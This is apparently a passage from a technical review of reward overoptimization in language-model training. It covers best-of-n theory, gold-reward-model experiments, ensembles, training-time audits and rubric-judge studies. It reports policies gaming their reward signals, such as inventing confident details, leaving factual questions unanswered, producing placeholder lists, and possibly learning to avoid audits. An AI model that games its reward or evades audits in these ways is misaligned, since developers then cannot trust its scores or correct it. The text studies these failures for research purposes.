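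This is evidence against heavy tails in these two models, though a stronger search might find more extreme scores. Light-tailed independent errors shouldn't cause the declines in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so those declines still need an explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails, and give an example in which light-tailed errors cause a decline. In their example, quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of the average receive scores with a random error whose standard deviation is 2, and all other responses are scored exactly right.

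This proxy is unbiased at every level of quality, and its overall correlation with quality is 0.52. But most of the highest-scoring responses are mediocre ones whose scores were raised by chance errors. Responses in the top 37% of scores are on average 0.74 standard deviations better than the mean, while those in the top 6% are only 0.37 better. If quality and error were both normally distributed and the correlation were the same, the top 6% would be about 1.0 standard deviation better than the mean.

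El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case, in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have their thickest tails among the worst responses. As selection on that proxy gets stronger, expected quality falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi give another example, in which large errors tend to accompany poor responses and a lighter tail makes quality fall faster, the reverse of what happens when errors are independent. Neither example is meant to describe an actual reward model, but they show that a statistic such as average error, variance or tail weight isn't enough by itself to show that a proxy is reliable.

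### The shape of the true-reward curve

Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking for methods with a setting for how hard they optimize, such as n, where a higher setting raises both the proxy reward and the KL divergence. Hacking occurs if true reward is higher at some setting than at every setting above it. The largest such setting is the hacking threshold, beyond which more optimization only does harm.

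They then state a theorem that, for best-of-n and several related methods, the curve of true reward against the setting has at most one turning point. The curve therefore has four possible shapes, which they connect to how true reward changes at the two ends of the proxy's range. For best-of-n, there is a simpler test of how the curve begins, because moving from one sample to two raises expected quality exactly when quality correlates positively with the proxy's percentile across ordinary responses. The end of the curve depends on whether quality is rising or falling as scores approach their maximum.

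| Shape of the true-reward curve | Quality and proxy across ordinary responses | Quality toward the very highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | Positively correlated | Rising |
| Rise, then fall (reward hacking) | Positively correlated | Falling |
| Immediate fall | Negatively correlated | Falling |
| Fall, then rise ("reward grokking") | Negatively correlated | Rising |

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose a response at proxy percentile u has quality u − u^10 + 0.5u^100. The best of n responses falls below percentile u with probability u^n, so the expected quality of best-of-n is

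n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + 0.5n/(n + 100)

This rises from 0.41 at n = 1 to 0.53 at n = 3, falls to 0.31 around n = 50, and then climbs back toward 0.5. The proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with n. The four shapes are the only possible ones if quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. This assumption about the reward model's errors is a reasonable simplification for a model that is right about most responses and wrong about the most extreme ones.

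If quality had a single turning point, tuning would be easy, because a team could increase n until quality began to drop and then stop. With more than one turning point, the first peak might not be the highest. In either case, the team needs a measure of quality other than the proxy, which keeps rising past every peak. The tuning procedure that Khalaf and colleagues propose therefore requires true-reward scores for a sample of responses.

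### When best-of-n is the best available choice

Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n, with a well-chosen n, is still close to the best possible way to use an imperfect reward model if the goal is a high true win rate.

A reward model's pairwise error is, ties aside, the share of pairs of ordinary responses that it ranks in the wrong order. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as before, so it can't give any ranking mistake more than n times its original weight. Its win rate according to the reward model therefore differs from its true win rate by at most n times the pairwise error.

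This bound is a weak guarantee. In the bell-curve example with a correlation of 0.7, the reward model misranks 25% of pairs, and for n = 16 the bound allows a gap of 400 percentage points, while the actual gap is 11 points. To guarantee a gap of at most 10 points at n = 16, the reward model would have to misrank at most about 0.6% of pairs. The bound is loose because it has to cover the worst case, in which all the mistakes are among the responses that best-of-n selects.

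Sriraman and Block's main result concerns how far best-of-n falls short of any better policy. If n is too small, the samples may not include the kind of response the better policy would write, and if n is too large, best-of-n selects responses that the reward model overrates. The best n balances these two problems, and no other method that only samples from the starting model and uses the same reward model can guarantee a much smaller shortfall.

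Huang and colleagues had earlier found that best-of-n is suboptimal for average true reward. The results differ because rare responses with enormous rewards can dominate an average but hardly affect a win rate. When every response is either right or wrong, the two goals are the same, and both analyses find that a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal.

Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that doesn't get worse as samples accumulate. It chooses at random from a fixed top fraction of the responses instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. With 1,600 samples and a fraction of one sixteenth, it would pick any of the top 100. More samples locate the cutoff more precisely without making the chosen response's score more extreme. But the right fraction depends on the pairwise error, which can't be determined from the proxy's scores alone.

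Without outside information of that kind, theory gives only a range. If a perfect judge of quality chose among 16 responses, its choice would beat a fresh response 16 times in 17, and the choice of a judge who always picked the worst would win once in 17 (assuming no two responses are equally good). So when best-of-16 wins 94% of comparisons under its own reward model, the true win rate could be anything from 6% to 94%. The reported figure is the top of that range, so it overstates the improvement unless the reward model picks the best response every time. How much it overstates the improvement depends on how well scores track quality among responses to the same prompt. Whether sampling more responses would help or hurt depends on how good the highest-scoring ones are.

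## Experiments with a gold reward model

Researchers need a second score to stand in for true quality when they measure how far it rises with the proxy score. Collecting human judgments at every level of optimization is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model instead, and several later studies follow their design.

### The original experiment

Gao and colleagues took their 6-billion-parameter gold model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with best-of-n or PPO.

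The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fit the gold score well. In both, R is the gain over the starting policy and d is the square root of the KL divergence (not the divergence itself):

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast further optimization reduces the gain. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. At twice that distance, or four times the KL, the gain is back to zero.

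For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is α − β log d − β, so the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. It returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

This table converts n to KL with the usual best-of-n formula. The last column uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.2, to show what such a curve looks like.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold gain |
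|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.36 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these coefficients, best-of-16 achieves about four fifths of the largest possible gain. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 loses only 7% of the gain, because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. For any α and β, overshooting the best distance by 30% reduces the gain by 9% but raises the proxy score by about 30%, since the proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d.

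Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. Their test of the reinforcement-learning formula was weaker. They fitted it to the early part of each curve and extrapolated to the rest. The reinforcement-learning formula also can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. They found both formulas by trial and error, and found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. Since α and β come from gold scores, a team with only a proxy score can't use either formula to estimate its real gain.

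### Proxy size, data, policy size and the KL penalty

Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly the same as the proxy grew, while β shrank smoothly. A small change in β has a large effect on the peak because β appears in an exponent. If α is 1 and β falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from 7.4 to 20.1 nats and the gain there rises from 1.36 to 1.79. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to errors on responses unlike those in the training data, so they interpret the trend as a sign that larger proxies are more robust.

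More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though the trend was less regular. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but training on 8,000 different comparisons did. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on test comparisons are equally robust to optimization, whether that error came from the proxy's size or the amount of data.

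A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. This is surprising, since one might expect a more capable policy to exploit the proxy sooner. But the comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger policies.

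A KL penalty worked like early stopping. At any given KL, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, but the proxy score was higher with it. A paper that compared methods by proxy reward at equal KL, as optimizer studies often do, could therefore credit the penalty with an improvement that doesn't appear in the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and they left the penalty out of their other reinforcement-learning runs.

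Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead of KL divergence. At first, reinforcement learning needs a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score eventually peaks higher. So the same gain on the same proxy can correspond to different gold gains, depending on the optimizer.

### Gold reward that levels off

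Other groups have reproduced the rise and fall in gold reward with open models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found the same pattern under PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model.

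Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found something different: the gold score leveled off and stayed there. They borrow the economists' term "rent" for proxy reward that the gold reward doesn't back, and they measure it as a share of the proxy gain:

unbacked share = 1 − (gold gain / proxy gain)

Both gains are in standard deviations of a common set of reference responses. A share of 0 means the whole proxy gain is real, and a share above 1 means quality fell.

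The gold score is the average of two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. The policies and proxies have 1 to 2 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, but the reinforcement-learning runs use only Qwen and Llama. Because the Qwen proxy learns faster, Wang and colleagues gave it less data so that both proxies chose the better response in 79.8% of test pairs. They then trained each policy against each proxy with reinforcement learning for 600 steps, three times per pairing.

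They also tested the starting and final policies on factual questions and on questions about nonexistent studies, laws and companies. The arrows show the change from before training to after.

| Policy | Proxy | Unbacked share of the proxy gain | Factual questions answered correctly | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 41% → 35% | 83% → 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 41% → 21% | 83% → 17% |
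| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 35% → 30% | 95% → 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 35% → 2% | 95% → 30% |

Between 34% and 59% of the proxy gain was therefore real by the gold models' standard. This share isn't fixed for a given proxy. In one run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, it was 7% at step 50 and 39% at step 600. The gold score in that run stopped improving around step 370, so almost all of the proxy gain after that had no matching gold gain. A paper that used the final proxy score would report a larger gain than one that stopped at step 370, even though the model was no better.

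The two proxies have a correlation of about 0.71 with the gold score. If the scores were jointly normal, ordinary regressional Goodhart would leave 29% of the proxy gain unmatched by the gold score, however strong the selection. Best-of-n at 4 nats came close to that, with 24% to 37% unmatched in the four pairings. Reinforcement learning finished well above that, after moving the policies 112 to 261 nats. The comparison is rough because the correlation may be different among responses to a single prompt, but it suggests that long training exposed errors in the proxies that sampling from the starting policy did not.

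Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to their KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had mostly set to zero. The gold score ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In single runs, the drop was 0.067 with a looser penalty and at most 0.007 with tighter ones. These results fit their explanation but come from only a few runs.

Behavior can also change a lot while the average gold score stays flat. After training against the Llama proxy, the Llama policy answered 2% of the factual questions correctly and left 98% unanswered, usually explaining how to look the answer up instead. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident detail, and the policies trained against it invented details nearly every time. Few of the prompts used for the gold average contain false premises or ask about things that don't exist, so the average can stay flat while the policy gets worse at handling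 such prompts.

Better proxies left less of the gain unbacked. For best-of-64, the unbacked share averaged 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000, across all nine pairings of the three families. Using a proxy from a different family made little difference. Proxies scored responses from their own family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations too high, but this bias existed before optimization and didn't grow, so subtracting the starting score mostly removes it.

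### Letting gold scores into training

Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce the unbacked share by auditing responses during training. An audited response receives its gold score instead of its proxy score, minus a fine if the proxy overrated it by more than a set tolerance. In the three conditions with random audits and fines, the fine multiplied by the audit probability always equals 1, so rarer audits carry larger fines.

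Once the gold score is part of the training reward, it is no longer held out. The main outcome is therefore how often two judges from a fourth model family, Google's Gemma 4, prefer the trained policy's response to the starting policy's. All of these runs use a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, and the last row adds a Llama proxy.

| Training condition | Responses audited | Unbacked share | Win rate under the judges |
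|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 41% | 66.6% |
| Random audits, fine of 50 | 2% | 20% | 67.2% |
| Random audits, fine of 20 | 5% | 21% | 70.9% |
| Random audits, fine of 5 | 20% | 11% | 71.4% |
| Audits where two proxies disagree, fine of 20 | 8.2% | 5% | 73.1% |
| Gold score for every response | 100% | −26% | 75.7% |
| Penalty for length | 0% | 60% | 60.4% |
| Lower of two proxies' scores | 0% | 22% | 61.4% |

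Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. The win rate rose by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in audit probability, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.5 points. This is probably because rare, very large fines make the training signal erratic, so a few fined responses dominate an update.

Auditing 2% of responses halved the unbacked share but raised the win rate by less than a point. Anyone who checked the result only with the gold model would have counted this as a success. Optimizing toward gold scores, even occasional ones, makes them a less reliable measure, just as it does with proxy scores.

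Targeted audits produced the highest win rate of any method except full gold training, but they used more audits than planned because the two proxies disagreed more as the policy changed. Per audit, they were no more effective than random audits. Slightly more responses fell just below the disagreement level that triggers an audit than with random audits, an excess of 3.6% (interval −0.2% to 7.6%). Such an excess would suggest that the policy was learning to avoid audits, but the interval includes zero.

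### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad and colleagues ask how the best achievable gain depends on M, the number of preference comparisons, and K, the KL divergence allowed. They derive this limit:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of gold reward among responses, and p is the fraction of all responses that would be relevant to a given prompt. Under the model's assumptions, each response's gold reward is an independent draw from a bell curve.

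A policy that has moved K nats can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive number t. Choosing t to minimize this bound gives a limit of σ√(2K). At the KL of best-of-16, the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, while best-of-16 with a perfect scorer gains 1.77.

The other argument is that the data limit how good a policy can be. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Because rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other response. A policy therefore can't do better than pick the best of those 2pM, and the best of that many draws from a bell curve is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above average. Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset and a policy that come within a constant factor of the combined limit.

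Adding data therefore helps very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%. Letting the policy move much further than log(pM) nats also makes little sense, because the data can't support a larger gain. The formula gives only an upper bound, so by itself it predicts that quality will level off, not that it will fall.

Real reward models generalize to new text, and p is only a rough proxy for how well they do so. Taken literally, the theory would rule out any gain on a new prompt if none of the possible responses to it had appeared in the comparisons. The evidence for the formula therefore comes mostly from experiments.

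Aouad and colleagues trained ten 0.6-billion-parameter proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by their 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy, they tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold gain. A straight line in √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this gain between proxies, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test couldn't distinguish it from √log M for these proxies. The test did favor √log M for proxies of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on labels without noise. The evidence that gain grows slowly with data is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

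These are also best-case gains because the researchers used gold scores to choose n for each proxy. A team with only the proxy could easily choose an n beyond the gold score's peak. Aouad and colleagues got similar results by reweighting sampled responses to imitate ideal reinforcement learning, but they didn't train a policy.

### Judges that compare responses

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* applies the design to language models that read two pieces of creative writing and write a verdict. The gold judge, which has 32 billion parameters, was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story in each pair got more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. Its labels were then used to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these give only an answer, and others write out their reasoning first.

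The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. But policies trained on the answer-only judges' preferences reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. Their average advantage was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. In five of the eight settings, the 95% interval for the advantage was entirely above zero. In a separate comparison of checkpoints from one reasoning judge, training with a checkpoint that was 79.2% accurate produced a better policy than training with a later one that was 82.3% accurate.

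Judge size mattered here too. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best answer-only judge was the largest, at 14 billion parameters, so a judge larger than the policy could still help. Weakening the pull toward the starting policy also raised the gold rating over most of the tested range, so these runs don't show that moving further from that policy is always harmful.

The answer-only judges' advantage may come partly from the gold judge, which is itself an answer-only model from the same Qwen family. As a check, a larger Qwen judge compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy. It preferred the story from the answer-only side 42 times, which is close to chance, though with so few pairs the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 63%.

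In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best checkpoint trained with an answer-only judge began with the same line. A judge that sees one prompt at a time can't detect this, however accurate it is, but a person who read ten of the stories would notice.

### Ensembles

One proposed remedy is to train several reward models and distrust a high score unless the models agree. Coste and colleagues trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

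Suppose the five proxies score one response 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0, and all score a second response 1.2. The first response has the higher average, 1.4, because of one extreme score. Its lowest score is 0.9, and subtracting half the variance from its average gives about 1.08, so both cautious rules choose the second response.

Under the gold model, the cautious rules prevented overoptimization in best-of-n, even at n = 12,500. When Coste and colleagues randomly flipped 25% of the training labels, the plain average did overoptimize. Ensembles raised the final gold score above a single proxy's by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. These gains would probably be smaller if each method used its best n, because the figures compare methods at the largest n, where a single proxy may already be past its peak.

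With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold score. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* gets a similar benefit with less compute by putting three scoring layers on one shared network.

*Helping or Herding?* is less encouraging. It trained its reward models on human preferences (and, for one task, factual-consistency labels) rather than on a gold model's labels, and it tested two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of the first kind differ only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Members of the second also differ in the seed for pretraining, the earlier and much longer stage of training, and they disagree more. Two models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time, although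 they were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs.

On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n had a win rate of 85.3% with a single proxy, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with one whose members differed in pretraining, as judged by a larger reward model. But that larger model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies. When the judge was PaLM 2, a general-purpose model not trained on those data, there was more evidence of reward hacking after reinforcement learning, and win rates fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

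All members of the ensemble shared some faults. About 8% of the assistant responses in the preference data used lists, but policies trained against an ensemble used them in around 50% of responses. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leaves fewer chances for factual errors. Averaging the scores or taking the lowest can't correct an error that all five models make. Models trained on the same data tend to make the same errors on text very different from that data.

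The two-proxy condition in Wang and colleagues' experiment raises the same doubt. Training on the lower of a Qwen and a Llama proxy's scores gave a final gold score of 1.78, slightly above the 1.67 from a single proxy, and cut the unbacked share from 41% to 22%. But the Gemma judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting one 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a single proxy. The size of this difference is uncertain because it comes from two training runs. Still, researchers who measured only the gold score would have concluded that the remedy worked.

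### Pessimism about unusual responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize responses that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual text, so a large error suggests that the reward model's score may be unreliable. Their version of best-of-n subtracts a multiple of that error from the score before choosing a response.

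They measure quality by whether the final answer is correct, so they need no gold model. The language model is Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The small network was trained only on responses to GSM8K, so the other two tests show how well the penalty transfers. Each cell gives accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) |
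|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Combining the reward model's score with a penalty for unfamiliar responses works best on GSM8K and nearly eliminates the decline. On the harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response works better. The penalty still works there, but mostly because the reward model was already poor at identifying good responses.

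Part of the benefit may come from format. Yu and colleagues show a long response whose answer was wrong and not in the required form. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000, while the penalized score ranked it 996th. Familiar responses tend to follow the required form, which helps when a program checks the answer but might matter much less to a person reading an open-ended reply.

### Errors that the gold model can't reveal

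In all the gold-model experiments, quality means whatever the gold model scores highly. This goes wrong in one of Gao and colleagues' examples, where the prompt is a riddle about something full of holes that still holds water. Among ten responses, the one a small proxy scored highest was the right answer, a sponge, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 30,000, the proxy's top response was a sentence about potholes damaging passing vehicles. The gold model gave that 0.55, so the extra samples counted as an improvement even though they led to a wrong answer. This is a single question, and the published curves average over many, but averaging doesn't remove an error that the gold model makes consistently.

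The gold model also supplied the labels used to train the proxies. If it overrates long or confident answers, the proxies learn to overrate them too, and the inflated scores count as real quality in the experiment. The gap between proxy and gold scores measures only how far the proxy departs from the gold model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a further gap, between what labelers choose and what people want, which their experiment does not measure.

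A second gold model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The two gold models in Wang and colleagues' study are built on different language models, but the same developers trained both with the same method. The two agree with each other on 91% of test pairs, while the Gemma judges agree with the gold models' average on 85% to 86%.

Real preference data is also noisier. Human labelers typically agree with each other on 60% to 75% of comparisons, according to Coste and colleagues, whereas the original gold model's labels were always consistent. The simulated noise in later studies is random. Coste and colleagues flipped labels regardless of how close the two responses were, while Aouad and colleagues made errors more likely when the gold scores were close, which changed 33.6% of the labels. Either way, the better response is still preferred more often than not, so with enough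 data the errors average out and the proxy learns the right ranking. But human errors can consistently favor one kind of answer, such as those that sound confident, and more data with the same bias would only train the proxy to reproduce it more precisely.

Gold experiments may be too pessimistic in one respect, because many of them use tiny proxies. Gao et al. and Wang et al. both found that better proxies lose less of their gain. A developer with a large reward model and plenty of data might therefore keep more of its gain than the 34% to 59% that survived in the Qwen and Llama runs, at least as far as random error is concerned.

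## Judge and rubric rewards checked against stronger judges and correct answers

In experiments with a gold reward model, the model used as the standard for quality also labels the proxy's training data. Researchers can instead check a reward against something that was not used to produce it, such as a stronger judge or a known correct answer. Several 2026 experiments do this for a newer form of reward, in which a language model scores each response against a rubric, or written list of criteria.

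### A checklist as the reward

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, reproduce the rubric for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. It has 16 criteria. Some concern medical content, such as whether the response says that the injury is most common between the ages of 1 and 4. Others ask for a brief answer, a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and at least two uses of each of the injury's technical names. A language-model judge marks every criterion as met or not met, and the reward is

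reward = weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the judge passes the response on the first and last, the reward is 0.7. Some rubrics also list faults, and a response earns a fault's weight by avoiding it.

Developers can read a rubric, which is an advantage over a reward model that outputs an unexplained number. But a rising rubric score, like a rising reward-model score, can have several causes. The responses may have improved, the policy may have found responses that the judge passes by mistake, or it may be meeting the listed criteria while getting worse in ways the list leaves out. A rubric can also include criteria that a good answer doesn't need to meet. For example, a doctor could answer a question about nursemaid's elbow well without using each technical name twice.

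Rubrics make it easier to compare scorers than it is with reward models, whose scales are arbitrary. When two judges use the same rubric, each score is the share of its criteria that the judge counts as met, so one score can be subtracted from the other. The difference may only reflect that one judge is stricter.

### Grading every checkpoint twice

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes four main training runs with Qwen2.5-7B, two on medical questions and two on science questions. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a better and more expensive judge. The evaluation panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

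The researchers then looked at new passes, which are criteria that the training judge passed at one checkpoint but had failed 25 training steps earlier. The table shows the share of their weight that came from criteria all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

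Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise when trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The training judges mostly erred by giving full credit for partly met criteria, crediting points that the response only implied, or accepting statements that were on the right topic but didn't make the specific point required. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both.

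The judge may pass a borderline criterion at one checkpoint and fail it at the next, so the same criterion can count as a new pass many times. As real learning slows, such criteria could make up more of the new passes even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge any more than before. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 65% of the medical gain was false.

The panel's scores show that part of the gain was real. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 midway through training, then fell to 0.36. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, the same policy rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. By these scores, it lost about a fifth of its gain, though the paper's text says a quarter. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316. Training with the weaker judge still improved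 on the starting model, but that judge's score kept rising after the improvement had ended, so it didn't show when to stop training.

The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write responses, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same responses without the rubric. The probabilities with and without the rubric get closer as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. Within each run, this closeness correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. A team without a panel could use this measure to decide when to stop training.

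### How much better the stronger judge is

All of these figures depend on the panel being right when it disagrees with the training judge. To test this, the researchers compared each model's verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using a score that weighs passes and fails equally and reaches 100 for perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79 and 81. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 on medicine and 75 on science, so it is a worse judge, but not by much. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 on both, within the panel's range.

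It is therefore hard to know whether the experts would agree with the panel or with GPT-OSS-120B on the fifth of its new passes that the panel rejects. The experts also graded responses from GPT-4 models, not from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to pass a judge. The training judge may be much less reliable on such a policy's responses, and so may the panel.

Yang and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by looking at whether the two judges' scores rise or fall. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, both graded the policy's responses to questions from other benchmarks. The medical test was the hard portion of HealthBench, and the science test was 368 questions from ResearchQA that were not in the training data.

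On the medical test, both judges' scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy rose at first. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On the science test, the score Claude gave fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600.

At that step, the two judges marked the individual criteria as follows:

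| Criteria, 8-billion-parameter policy | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini passes | 87.7% | 89.5% |
| Claude passes | 48.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini passes, Claude rejects | 41.5% | 43.4% |
| Claude passes, GPT-4o-mini rejects | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Claude therefore rejected nearly half of what GPT-4o-mini passed. This could just mean that Claude is stricter. If Claude were stricter by a constant amount, the gap would be large at every checkpoint, including the first, and would not be evidence of any effect of training.

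The gap between two judges' scores can grow even when they agree about the improvement. If a strict judge always gives half the score of a lenient one, and the lenient score doubles from 40% to 80%, the strict score doubles from 20% to 40% and the gap grows from 20 to 40 points. But if the scores differ by a constant amount or a constant ratio, one can't fall while the other rises. That happens only when the judges disagree about whether the newer responses are better, so curves that move in opposite directions are much better evidence than a gap.

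They still don't prove which judge is right. If Claude graded more harshly as the policy's style changed, its scores could fall even if the responses got no worse. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, so they looked at the responses. Late in training, these were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which supports Claude's lower scores. Every late response in the science run also reached the maximum length, so some of the steep fall there may come from answers being cut off.

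To remedy this, Yang and colleagues leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the policy can't rely on any one criterion. They also tried a method from earlier work that gives more weight to criteria on which the policy's responses differ. The table gives average scores over steps 400 to 600 for the 8-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4o-mini gives the training reward on the training questions, and Claude scores responses on the separate tests.

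| Criteria used at each step | Medical: training reward | Medical: Claude | Science: training reward | Science: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98.0% | 28.2% | 94.8% | 50.4% |
| About 30% left out | 97.8% | 29.2% | 96.3% | 56.8% |
| About 50% left out | 97.6% | 30.1% | 95.7% | 57.4% |
| All, reweighted | 97.7% | 27.0% | not tested | not tested |

The medical training rewards are all within half a point of each other, and Claude ranks the method with the highest reward third. Judged by training reward alone, leaving criteria out would have shown no benefit. The benefit was measured in single runs and appears only late in training. Ordinary training peaked at 31.2% and 67.5% under Claude, higher than any of the later averages in the table, so anyone with access to Claude's scores would gain more by stopping ordinary training early than by leaving criteria out.

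### A planted bias

With two real judges, nobody knows exactly what the training judge gets wrong. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known error to the training reward. The reward is an ordinary rubric score, plus 0.5 if the response has a certain irrelevant feature: particular words, blessings, self-praise or a fixed format. The same model, Qwen3.5-27B, gives the rubric score and detects the feature, so the experiment doesn't check the training judge against a stronger one.

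They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on two datasets, one of instruction-following tasks and one of medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the ordinary rubric score stalled or fell. In the other two, the policy never learned to produce the feature, probably because it was rare in ordinary responses. A biased judge therefore doesn't always lead to exploitation within a given amount of training.

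The policies learned to exploit some biases by step 68 and others only after step 450. They tended to exploit a bias sooner if the feature the judge favored was already more common in good responses than in bad ones. Such biases are harder to catch when checking a judge in advance, because rewarding a feature that usually accompanies quality looks harmless.

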